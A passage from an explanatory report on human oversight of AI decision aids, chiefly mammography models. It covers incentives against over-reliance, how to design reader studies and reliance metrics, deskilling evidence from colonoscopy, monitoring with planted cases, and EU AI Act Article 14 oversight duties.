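The evidence for it is indirect. Buçinca and colleagues mention clinical studies in which steps taken at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching clinicians about common errors in thinking. As described earlier, physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned worse when given flawed advice. But both findings concern general teaching, whereas training on a particular model's mistakes is closer to the note about an odd layout in the flat-price experiments, which helped people notice when the model's price was wrong.

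The main risk of training is that radiologists become suspicious of the model's advice on every scan. In the earlier example, extra caution on the 100 scarred scans avoided about 10 errors. If training also made a radiologist reject 2% more of the right advice on the other scans, she would make about 17 extra errors, and the hospital would be worse off. Training should therefore include scans that the model reads well. A reminder that appears only on scarred scans would supplement the training at the moment of decision.

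### Paying for correct disagreement

If a right answer earns the same pay whether a reviewer copies it or works it out, she has the same reason to accept advice unchecked as people in the maze experiments. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that she will accept the model's answer whenever

model's chance of being right ≥ her own chance − effort / (reward + penalty)

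Suppose a right answer earns her 6p, a wrong one costs her nothing, and she values the effort of working out the answer at 1.5p. The last term is then 0.25, so she will accept answers from a model that is right 60% of the time even if she would be right 80% of the time on her own. A bonus for each right answer she works out herself removes the problem if the bonus equals the value of her effort divided by her chance of being right, which is 1.5p/0.8, or about 1.9p.

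One experiment tested bonuses with 180 people, who had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted images with a model's help. One group earned 6p for each right answer. Another earned 3p, plus 3p if they had chosen to solve the image themselves. A third earned 3p, plus 6p if they had chosen to solve the image themselves and the model had low confidence on it.

| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus where the model was unsure |
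|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the model's answer without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy on images where people do better than the model | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy on images where the model does better than people | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Images finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The bonuses clearly changed how often people accepted the model's answer, but it is less clear that they improved decisions. The targeted bonus raised accuracy by one percentage point, about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is normally far too small an effect to detect with groups of 60 people. The reported statistical significance seems to depend on how the analysis weighted participants. The targeted group also found the work more demanding and finished fewer images. Based on these averages, they gave about 15.4 right answers in five minutes,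 compared with 16.3 for the group without a bonus.

Holstein and colleagues also found that people with a bonus often chose to solve an image themselves and then gave the model's answer. The researchers interpret this as gaming the system, and some participants admitted doing it. But the measure also counts people who reached the model's answer on their own, so it overstates how often people gamed the system.

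An organisation that pays such bonuses needs the model's confidence to be calibrated, or the money will go to the wrong cases. It also needs to know the right answers, which rules out much of medicine, where outcomes may not be known for years. A hospital that pays fixed salaries could apply the same reasoning by giving radiologists extra time for the scans on which the model is unsure.

### Choosing a remedy

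Whether to make people more sceptical at all depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If following wrong advice and rejecting right advice are about equally harmful, and the model is right at least 90% of the time, applying the remedies above to every case would probably lower accuracy. If following wrong advice does much more harm, the remedies may be worth using.

How many cases to apply a remedy to depends on time pressure. In the earlier example, adding a 20-second check to each of the 100 scarred scans takes 33 minutes and avoids about 10 errors. Adding it to all 1,000 scans takes more than five and a half hours, and the team makes more errors.

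The user's skill affects which remedy will work. De Jong suggests that withholding advice may help novices learn to reason independently, while experts who can judge advice directly may find this tedious. Someone who can't judge a case at all will not learn to do so from a delay or a bonus. For written advice, linked sources may help users who can read them critically. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that people relied less on wrong answers that came with sources.

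| Situation | What to try first | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Following wrong advice is much worse than rejecting right advice, and there is time | Ask for the user's answer before showing advice | More rejected right advice |
| Errors cost about the same, and the model is much better than the user | Show the advice immediately, with its accuracy | Users miss most of the model's errors |
| Errors cost about the same, and the model is often wrong | Show evidence for and against each option | Misleading evidence |
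| Time is short, and the model has known weak spots | Train users on those cases and show a reminder when one appears | Suspicion spreads to other cases |
| Time is short, and the model's confidence is well calibrated | Require a check only when confidence is low | Confident errors pass unchecked |
| The user is still learning | Contrastive explanations, or an answer before advice | Slower work, and gains that may not last |
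| The user is an expert who often overrules good advice | Show advice only when the user is unsure and the model is sure | No help when the expert is confident and wrong |
| The user can't judge the case without the model | Send doubtful cases to someone who can | Expert time |

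## Testing the team before it is used

After a hospital chooses a display, it still doesn't know how its radiologists will behave with its model, because nearly all published results come from other models, other cases and often other kinds of people. It can find out by running a study on past scans with known outcomes, but the results won't apply if the study differs too much from the real work.

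### The real decision and the real staff

The study should ask radiologists to decide whether to call a woman back, as they will at work. Researchers often use a quicker stand-in, such as asking people to predict the model's answer, assuming that someone who can predict a model will also use it well. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption with photographs of meals.

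In one experiment, 183 online participants saw each meal's true fat content and predicted whether a simulated AI would judge it to be above a given level. In a second experiment, 102 participants judged the fat content themselves, most of them with the AI's advice. The AI was right on 75% of meals. Its explanations were either photographs of meals it classed as similar or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

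| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-in task: trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Stand-in task: AI's answer predicted correctly | 64% | 64% |
| Real decision: trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Real decision: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real decision: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Accuracy scores on the stand-in task did not predict the 15-point gap that appeared when people made the real decision with wrong advice. Ratings from the real decision were misleading, because people trusted and preferred the ingredient list even though it left them more vulnerable to the AI's errors. Ratings from the stand-in task happened to favour the better display, but that experiment could not have shown that it was better.

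Buçinca and colleagues think the tasks differed because predicting the AI's answer forces people to study the explanation, while someone making a decision can ignore it. Each participant saw only three wrong AI answers with each kind of explanation, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the main results held when they repeated both experiments. Of 11 people they asked to think aloud while making the real decision, 8 preferred the explanations that showed similar meals, as in the stand-in task. Talking may have made them pay more attention to the explanations, so a hospital that wants to hear its radiologists' reasoning should ask for it in a session separate from the test.

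The participants matter as much as the task. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used laypeople or novices, and 7 simulated the AI. A hospital should test with its own radiologists, both junior and senior, and with the version of the model it plans to install.

### Four conditions

The study needs scores for the radiologist alone, the model alone, the team without an explanation and the team with one. In the experiment on the real decision about meals, for example, people alone were right 46% of the time, people with advice 68%, and people with advice and an explanation 74%. Without the group given only advice, the whole 28-point gain would seem to come from the explanation, when 22 points came with the advice alone. The model alone was right 75% of the time, slightly more often than people with both.

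Even the last 6 points are less certain than they look. Buçinca and colleagues report them as statistically significant, but their test seems to treat 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent. If each person's answers had a correlation of just 0.05 with each other, chance could easily produce a gap this large.

A hospital can have every radiologist work in all three conditions that involve a person without showing anyone the same scan twice. It divides the scans into three sets and the radiologists into three groups, and gives each group a different set in each condition. Every scan then appears in every condition, so no display can look worse just because it was tested on harder scans. The order of the conditions should also vary between groups, because people get faster with practice.

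In the team conditions, the software should record each person's judgement before and after it shows the advice. Twenty of the 22 studies in the review did this, because the two reliance rates can't be calculated without both judgements. If the hospital plans to show advice immediately in daily use, it should test that arrangement as well, since asking for a first answer can change what people do.

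### What readers know and what they aim for

A study can show that people chose badly only if it gave them enough information to choose well. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, examined 39 studies that claimed to find flaws in people's decisions with AI. Only 10 had at least one condition that gave participants enough information for an ideal reasoner to work out the best choice.

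They illustrate the problem with an invented study in which people decide whether to book flights. Participants know that a model predicts delays with 80% accuracy, but not how common delays are. Suppose the model is right on 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones. If half of all flights are late, a predicted delay is right 80% of the time. If only 10 in 100 are late, the model correctly flags 8 of them and wrongly flags 18 punctual flights, so a predicted delay is right only 31% of the time. A participant who ignores the warning may be under-relying on the model or reasoning well, and the researchers can't tell which.

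Test sets for radiologists usually contain far more cancers than ordinary screening, where about 6 women in 1,000 have one. A radiologist who expects cancer to be that rare in the test will doubt some of the model's marks that she should believe. The hospital should tell her what share of the test scans show cancer, and how often the model is right when it marks a scan and when it doesn't.

Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomised comparison can still show that one display produces better decisions than another, even if participants lack this information. It can't show that the participants were biased. The missing information therefore matters less to a hospital that only wants to choose a display than to one that wants to know why its radiologists make mistakes.

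Participants also need to know what counts as a good answer. In 25 of the 39 studies, researchers paid participants by one rule and judged them by another, or paid everyone the same. Suppose a hospital considers a missed cancer 20 times as bad as a needless recall. Recalling a woman is then worthwhile if her chance of cancer is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. But if the study pays a fixed sum for each correct answer, the radiologist earns most by recalling only women whose chance is above 50%. She would then clear a scan to which she gives a 10% chance of cancer, although the hospital would want the woman recalled. A hospital that pays salaries can tell her the 20-to-1 weighting and score her by it.

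Studies that ask people for probabilities need a scoring rule under which honest answers score best. Suppose a radiologist thinks the chance of cancer is 70%, and the penalty is the distance between her figure and the outcome (1 for cancer, 0 for none). Her expected penalty is 0.42 if she reports 70% and only 0.30 if she reports 100%, so she does better by exaggerating. If the penalty is the square of the distance, she does better by reporting 70%, with an expected penalty of 0.21 compared with 0.30 for reporting 100%.

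The hospital must also decide whether to reveal the right answer after each scan. Earlier experiments that combined feedback with explanations tended to find more synergy, but none of them varied the feedback. The safest choice is to give radiologists the same feedback in the test that they will get at work. If they will learn biopsy results weeks later, or never, immediate answers during the test will make the team look better than it will be in practice. If the hospital does plan regular feedback, the test should include it and report the later scans separately, because an average over the whole session hides any learning. According to *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, the typical experiment had one session, no practice and a median of 30 cases, which leaves little time to learn.

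### The best score the information allows

When a team scores 84 out of 100, the hospital needs to know how much better the team could have done. The rational benchmark from *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* is the score of an ideal reader who sees the scan, the person's first answer and the model's answer. This reader knows how often the person and the model are each right on scans of that kind, and picks the answer more likely to be right. The baseline is the score of the person or the model alone, whichever is higher.

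In the earlier example of 100 scans, the radiologist and the model were both right on 72 and disagreed on 24. Suppose 8 of those 24 scans show old surgery.

| Disagreements | Scans | Model right | Radiologist right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old surgery | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| No surgery | 16 | 14 | 2 |

The ideal reader sides with the radiologist on the 8 scans with old surgery and with the model on the other 16. This gets 20 disagreements right, for a total of 92. The model alone scores 88, so combining the two can add at most 4. Choosing correctly in every disagreement would give 96, but no reader can count on that, because nothing in this information separates the two scans without surgery that the model got wrong from the 14 it got right.

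The real radiologist scored 84 and followed the model in 8 of the 24 disagreements. The best anyone could do while following it exactly 8 times is to choose 8 scans without surgery. On average, the model would be right on 7 of those. The radiologist's own answers would be right on 1 of the other 8 scans without surgery and on 6 of the 8 with it. That makes 14 correct, for a total of 86. The framework then divides her shortfall into two parts:

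reliance loss = (benchmark − best score at her rate) / (benchmark − baseline) = (92 − 86) / 4 = 1.5

discrimination loss = (best score at her rate − actual score) / (benchmark − baseline) = (86 − 84) / 4 = 0.5

Reliance loss comes from following the model too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong scans. Dividing both losses by 4 expresses them as multiples of the most that teamwork could add. Three quarters of this radiologist's shortfall comes from following the model too rarely, so telling her how accurate it is on scans without surgery would probably help more than a new heat map. A colleague who also scored 84 but followed the model 16 times would have no reliance loss. She would need help telling the model's good advice from its bad advice.

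The framework changes how we read some well-known experiments. In Bansal and colleagues' LSAT experiment, people followed the model more often than was ideal, but this barely lowered their performance. Nearly all their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In Lai and Tan's 2019 study of fake hotel reviews, the model was so much better than the people that the benchmark was barely above the baseline, so no display could have produced much synergy. A hospital can check for this limit before it tests any display, since the calculation needs only the radiologists' unaided answers and the model's outputs.

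In a third experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who answered before seeing the advice had a lower reliance loss than those who saw it immediately, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. This supports testing the team with answers and advice in the same order that the hospital will use.

The benchmark rises to 96 if analysts divide the scans so finely that each one is its own kind, because the calculation then in effect uses the correct answers. The hospital should therefore choose a few broad kinds in advance. The framework assumes that the final answer is either the person's or the model's, so it doesn't cover a doctor who sees the advice and thinks of a third diagnosis.

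### Ten errors per reader

Suppose the model is wrong on 5% of scans and each radiologist reads 200 scans with its advice, including 10 that it gets wrong. If a radiologist follows the wrong advice on 3 of those 10, her over-reliance is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 7% to 65%, which is too wide to show whether she is careful or careless.

Pooling decisions from several readers helps when comparing displays. Suppose separate groups of readers test two displays, and each reader makes 10 decisions on wrong advice. If all decisions are independent, detecting a fall in over-reliance from 40% to 20% with 80% probability takes about 80 of these decisions per display, or 8 readers. If decisions by the same reader have a correlation of 0.2, the number needed grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, to about 23 readers per display. Having each reader use both displays lowers the number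 somewhat, because it compares each reader with herself.

If all the readers see the same 200 scans, the result also depends on the same 10 model errors, which may be unusually easy or hard to spot. A hospital with 2,000 suitable past scans could instead give 20 readers 200 each, so that two people read every scan. This would produce about 200 decisions on 100 different errors, and every reader would see the model make errors at its natural rate. That is enough to learn about the group, but not about any one radiologist.

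Testers can instead add errors. If 40 of a reader's 200 scans come with wrong advice and she follows it on 12 of them, her over-reliance is again 30%, but the interval narrows to between 17% and 47%. However, the model she is working with is now right only 80% of the time. The chance of it giving 20 correct answers in a row is about 1%, compared with 36% for a model that is right 95% of the time. She has less opportunity to grow complacent and more reason to be suspicious, so the test will probably understate her over-reliance and overstate her under-reliance.

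Part of this distortion is easy to correct. On a yes-or-no question, if e is the share of scans on which the model is wrong, then

team's error rate = e × (wrong advice followed) + (1 − e) × (right advice rejected)

A reader who follows 30% of wrong advice and rejects 10% of right advice makes errors on 14% of the test scans, but the formula predicts 11% at the natural rate. The formula can't correct for changes in the 30% and the 10%. To check for such changes, the hospital can give some readers the natural mix and see whether their pooled rates are similar to the other readers'. It should also tell each group how accurate the model is on the scans that group will see. Hullman and colleagues found studies whose stated accuracy figure didn't match the cases participants saw.

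The added errors should include both false alarms and cancers that the model failed to mark. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, argue that clinicians treat the lack of a mark as reassurance, and that the harm goes unnoticed because the record shows only that the clinician missed something. The paper is conceptual and has no new data, but its argument fits the small study described earlier, in which readers missed more unmarked cancers when they had AI. The test should also record a first judgement on every scan. Karraz and Shahin argue that asking for a first judgement can't help with unmarked cases, but that is true only if the software asks for one just on marked scans.

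### What to report

Studies of reliance are hard to compare because they report so many different measures. Of the 22 studies in the review, 16 reported accuracy, 13 over-reliance, 10 relative AI reliance, 9 relative self-reliance and 8 under-reliance. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight how often they switched to its answer, whether or not the AI was right.

A hospital should report accuracy in all four conditions, with errors weighted by harm, and both reliance rates with the counts behind them. If it also published the counts of all eight patterns of first answer, advice and final answer, anyone could calculate the other measures. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have somewhat neglected under-reliance. Questionnaires can still reveal that staff dislike a display too much to use it.

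These measures suit questions with one right answer. If a language model drafts reports, the hospital could have specialists mark the errors in each draft beforehand, then count how many errors the radiologist leaves in and how many correct statements she removes.

The hospital should write down its analysis plan before the first reading. Three pairs of conditions, five measures and three levels of seniority make 45 comparisons, and about two of them will look significant by chance even if nothing differs. Haag found that explanations appeared to help most in studies with a high risk of bias, which suggests how much loose methods can affect results. Hullman and colleagues also recommend simulating the study first. If the planned analysis can't distinguish an ideal reader with the model's advice from one without it, the study needs more or different scans.

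### Checklist

| Item | Ready when |
|---|---|
| Decision | Readers make the choice they make at work, on the same screen and with similar time pressure |
| Model and readers | The study uses the version to be installed and a mix of the staff who will use it |
| Conditions | Person alone, model alone, team without explanation and team with explanation all cover the same scans |
| Room for synergy | The benchmark is clearly above the better member, or the hospital is seeking only augmentation |
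| Judgements | The software stores a first and a final answer for every scan, marked or not, and a separate group tests immediate advice if the hospital plans to use it |
| Information | Readers know how common cancer is in the test set and how accurate the model is on it |
| Scoring | Readers and analysts use the same weights for missed cancers and needless recalls |
| Feedback | Readers learn outcomes as often as they will at work |
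| Errors | The pooled number of wrong outputs is large enough for the main comparison and includes missed cancers |
| Analysis | A dated plan names the main comparison, the kinds of scan, the rules for excluding data, and the result that would stop the hospital from using the model |

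## Keeping the team reliable over months of use

This kind of test takes each radiologist a few days. It can show how she uses the model at first, but not how well she will read scans alone after a year of working with it, or how carefully she will check the scans it leaves unmarked. By then the model and the patients may have changed too.

### What automation leaves to the person

The first problem is that skills fade without use. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about the control rooms of industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. The operator then needs the skill to steady the process and the knowledge to find the fault. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around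 the target. Bainbridge adds that a once experienced operator who has mostly been watching may now be an inexperienced one (quoted in Inner Airmanship's *Isn't it ironic, don't you think*, 2018). Operators also take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

Deferral creates the same problem. If the model clears the easy scans, the radiologist sees only hard ones and gets less practice at recognising a normal breast. But reading scans differs from controlling a plant by hand, and most of the evidence on whether doctors lose such skills comes from colonoscopy.

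### Two studies that disagree

At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible polyps during colonoscopy, and switched it on or off depending on the date of the examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists, who had an average of 27.6 years' experience, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

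Several details make it doubtful that the doctors had lost skill. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Nobody recorded how long the doctors spent looking. Even with the software on, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, which suggests that the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. About two thirds of the shortfall came from the five female endoscopists, whose rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. Very high starting rates also tend to fall back by themselves.

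The change was also oddly fast. The analysis included about 39 AI-assisted colonoscopies per endoscopist, and it would be surprising if that erased a skill built up over decades. If the effect is real, a change in attention seems more likely, and Budzyń and colleagues also suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the software was off.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It found no significant change between the first and last phases.

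| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| Unaided work after exposure to AI | On days with AI off, while still using it on other days | After the AI had been removed |
| What counted as a detection | An adenoma of any size | A polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Unaided rate before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3% and 27.2%; inexperienced: 31.9% and 36.3% |
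| Main confounders | Suspended screening, heavier workload | Months of ordinary learning, and a different mix of patients |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the AI is gone. That is possible, but *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) found no decline at a Japanese hospital where doctors also did unaided work while AI was in use. The hospital put the software in half of its examination rooms, and the finding covers the other half from 2021 to 2023. However, ordinary improvement over those three years could have hidden a loss.

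Another possible explanation is that the studies used different measures. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed (0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after). If doctors were missing only small growths, the Norwegian study would not have detected it.

The Norwegian study's confidence interval for experienced endoscopists also includes a moderate loss, of about 5 points. These endoscopists found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it. The inexperienced endoscopists had about 17 months between the first and last phases to improve regardless of the AI, and three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

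The Polish result is therefore a good reason for a hospital to measure its doctors' unaided skill, but it does not reliably predict how much skill they will lose. In their reply to letters about the study, the researchers call it hypothesis-generating and point to earlier aviation research, in which heavy automation had weakened pilots' manual flying.

In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that a doctor who searches less may be directing her attention elsewhere, for instance to exposing more of the bowel wall, and that this is unsafe only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. Arithmetic partly supports them. In a meta-analysis of 20 trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, software raised detection from 28.4% to 36.5% on average. If such software were out of order 2% of the time, and unaided detection fell to 22.4%, the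 overall rate would still be 36.2%. Lost skill does more harm when the software is on and misses something, which happens far more often than a breakdown.

The Polish figures also show how a hospital could misjudge the effect of introducing AI. If it compared only days with AI on and off, the software would seem to raise detection by 2.9 percentage points (25.3% against 22.4%). But detection with AI was 3.1 points lower than before the launch, a drop the hospital would miss if it had no earlier records.

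### Watching for rare errors

Vigilance is the ability to keep looking carefully for something that rarely appears. Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year, 30 of which show cancer. If the model marks 90% of the cancers and 5% of the healthy scans, she has about 4,700 unmarked scans to read, and 3 of them show cancer. If an update lets the model mark 97% of the cancers, the unmarked scans include about one cancer a year.

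This makes careful reading hard to sustain, because the radiologist finds that the model was right about nearly every scan it left unmarked. Karraz and Shahin argue that the longer a system's good record lasts, the more reassured people feel when it marks nothing. At the rates in the small British experiment described earlier, the radiologist would find about two of the three cancers the model leaves unmarked each year if she searched as carefully as she does without it, and about one if she relaxed. That difference is too small to notice in one person's results.

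### A better model and a worse team

What a radiologist has learned about the model can mislead her even if she is attentive. In the earlier example, a hospital taught its radiologists that the model is weak on scarred tissue. Suppose they now read those scans themselves and accept the model's label on the rest. Reading alone, they would be right on 90% of scans of scarred breasts and 90% of scans of dense breasts. Suppose the supplier then updates the model.

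| Kind of scan | Number | Old model right | New model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarred | 100 | 60 | 92 |
| Dense | 200 | 188 | 164 |
| Other | 700 | 652 | 672 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 928 |

With the old model, the team gets 90 + 188 + 652 = 930 scans right. With the new one, it gets 90 + 164 + 672 = 926. The new model alone gets 28 more scans right than the old one, but the team does slightly worse than before, and worse than the new model alone. If the radiologists switched to reading the dense scans themselves, the team would get 944 right. They need to be told that the model's weak spot has moved, because they will rarely see enough errors to discover it.

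A change in the patients can have the same effect even when the model stays the same. Suppose a model marks 90% of cancers and 5% of healthy scans. In screening, where 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, about 10% of its marks are right. If the screening programme closes and the hospital sees mainly women with symptoms, of whom 60 in 1,000 have cancer, about 53% of its marks are right. A radiologist who has learned to dismiss nine marks in ten will now dismiss many cancers.

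Staff may not notice that a model performs badly. Sánchez describes a sepsis model in clinical use that had an area under the curve of 0.63 when outside researchers tested it. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it gave the higher score to the patient with sepsis only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A clinician can recognise an absurd score for one patient, but routine use had not revealed how unreliable the scores were overall.

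### When overrides fall from 12% to 3%

The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of the model's outputs that staff reject. Suppose it was 12% at launch and is 3% a year later. The model may have improved, or staff may have stopped checking, much as people stop reading an agent's approval requests. The table shows both possibilities for 1,000 yes-or-no cases.

| | At launch | Later: better model | Later: inattentive staff |
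|---|---|---|---|
| Model's errors | 100 | 25 | 100 |
| Overrides | 120 | 30 | 30 |
| Overrides that were right | 80 (67%) | 20 (67%) | 20 (67%) |
| Model's errors that staff overrode | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Team's errors | 60 | 15 | 90 |

The share of overrides that were right is worth tracking because staff improve on the model only while that share is above half. But it is the same in all three columns, so it can't distinguish a better model from inattentive staff. The share of the model's errors that staff overrode does distinguish them.

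To calculate it, the hospital has to find the errors that staff accepted, which the override log doesn't contain. It can ask specialists to judge a random sample of 200 accepted cases without seeing the model's output. They should find about 1 error with the better model and about 16 with the inattentive staff. Breast screening would need a far larger sample, because so few of the women screened have cancer.

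### Planted cases and unaided days

A more efficient way to check whether people catch rare errors is to plant test cases with known answers in their ordinary worklist. Airport security does something similar with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of bags. Suppose ten radiologists read 12,500 scans in three months, and the hospital adds 100 old scans. The model's output is wrong on 40 of these, including cancers it failed to mark, and right on the other 60. This adds less than 1% to the radiologists' work. If they catch 32 of the 40 errors, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate is 64% to 91%. If they catch 8, the interval is 9% to 36%. Their responses to the 60 right outputs show whether they have started to reject good advice.

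Staff should know that planted cases exist, because it is fair and gives them a reason to keep looking. The software must reveal each one immediately after the decision, so that nobody calls in a patient unnecessarily. The cases must also look like current ones, since a radiologist who recognises an old scan will read it more carefully. Individual results would be based on about four errors each, far too few to judge anyone by.

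Planted cases only show how people work with the model, so the hospital also needs periods of unaided work to find out how they perform without it. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend such periods, along with separate audits of performance with and without AI. Choosing the days at random makes the comparison fairer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like the Polish one, from 28.4% to 22.4%, the hospital needs about 820 colonoscopies before launch and 820 unaided ones afterwards. A department that does 4,000 a year and switches the software off one day in ten would need about two years to collect the unaided ones, and would learn little about any one doctor.

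If the software helps, patients lose that benefit on days when doctors work without it. In Norway, inexperienced endoscopists found polyps in 39.5% of patients with AI and 31.9% before they had it, while experienced ones did not improve. A hospital with similar results could give most of its unaided days to experienced doctors. Trainees also need unaided practice, because they may never develop a skill if the software always supplies it, but they could get some of that practice from recorded videos. Mori, Kopylov and colleagues write in *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* that the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy found too little evidence to recommend when trainees should start using AI. The society advises monitoring detection rates before, during and after adoption, and says hospitals may consider withdrawing a system if unwanted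 effects appear.

The thresholds below are judgements that a hospital should adjust to its own numbers.

| What to measure | How often | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate for each kind of case | Monthly | It rises or falls by a third |
| Share of overrides that were right | Quarterly, as outcomes arrive | It drops below half, if both kinds of error are equally harmful |
| Share of planted errors that staff caught | Quarterly | It is clearly below the rate in the test before launch |
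| Share of planted right outputs that staff accepted | Quarterly | It is clearly below the rate in the test before launch |
| Results on unaided days | Yearly, for the whole department | They are clearly below the record from before launch, with a similar mix of patients |
| Model's accuracy on recent cases with known outcomes | Quarterly | Any kind of case has become clearly worse |

### Re-testing after a change

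Before a hospital switches to a new version of a model, it should run the old and new versions on the same stored cases, which takes no radiologist's time. It should compare accuracy on each kind of scan and count the cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, because staff have learned to trust the model on those. In the example above, the overall score rose even though at least 24 dense scans went from right to wrong. The stored set should also include recent cases, so that it reflects the patients the hospital sees now.

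If the model has not become worse on any kind of case and its weak spots are the same, a short notice to staff is probably enough. If a weak spot has moved, the hospital should first change the training and the reminders, then repeat a small version of the test with readers before switching. Either way, the hospital can plant more test cases for the first month or two. A new scanner, a new group of patients or a change in who reads the scans should prompt the same checks.

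These rules work only if the hospital knows when the model has changed. Suppliers that run language models on their own servers can replace a version without any sign on the user's screen. The contract should therefore fix the version and require the supplier to give notice of changes and to keep the old version available until the hospital has tested the new one.

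## What the law asks of the human decision-maker

A hospital may keep a radiologist involved in reading scans because the law requires it, whether or not the radiologist and the model together do better than the model alone. The assumption behind such laws is that a person who can see a model's output and overrule it will protect the patient. The European Union has some of the most detailed rules of this kind, in its AI Act and its personal data law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

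### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include programs for hiring, credit scoring and policing, as well as AI in many medical devices. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists five things the overseer must be able to do. The right-hand column compares them with evidence from earlier sections.

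| The overseer must be able to | What the evidence suggests |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice faults | Staff can learn a model's weak spots if someone tells them, but most see too few errors to notice a change themselves |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Awareness may not be enough, since training in AI did not reliably protect physicians from flawed advice |
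| Interpret the output correctly | Heat maps showed clinicians that a model was looking at irrelevant bone, but did not reliably protect them from its biased predictions |
| Ignore, override or reverse the output | Overriding is easy, but in four of seven clinical studies clinicians rejected right advice more often than wrong advice |
| Stop the system | This helps with an agent that keeps acting, but not with a single label on a scan |

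Article 14 requires the supplier to make oversight possible, but it doesn't require anyone to show that the overseer catches errors. A supplier might try to satisfy the item on automation bias with a warning in the manual. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on suppliers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. The hospital controls much of that context, such as how many scans a radiologist reads in a shift. Article 26 does require organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

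A regulator could read the word "effectively" more strictly and ask for evidence from the kind of reader test described earlier, which would make Article 14 a duty about results.

For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each reviewer accepts 40% of false matches. If their errors are independent, both will accept 16%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, which is plausible because they look at the same two photographs, both will accept 28%. The check also rejects some true matches. If each reviewer independently rejects 10% of them, 19% will fail the check. EU or national lawmakers can waive the check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, although a false match in these settings can deprive someone of their liberty.

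### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before that date, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

| Systems | High-risk duties, including Article 14, apply from |
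|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, for example in hiring, education, credit and policing | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly. A supplier that has lawfully sold even one unit by then can keep selling the same type and model. A private clinic could therefore buy a mammogram program in 2029 that has never had to meet Article 14, although the rules for medical devices would still apply.

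The amendment also weakened the general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy", and now have to take measures to support its development.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, people can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

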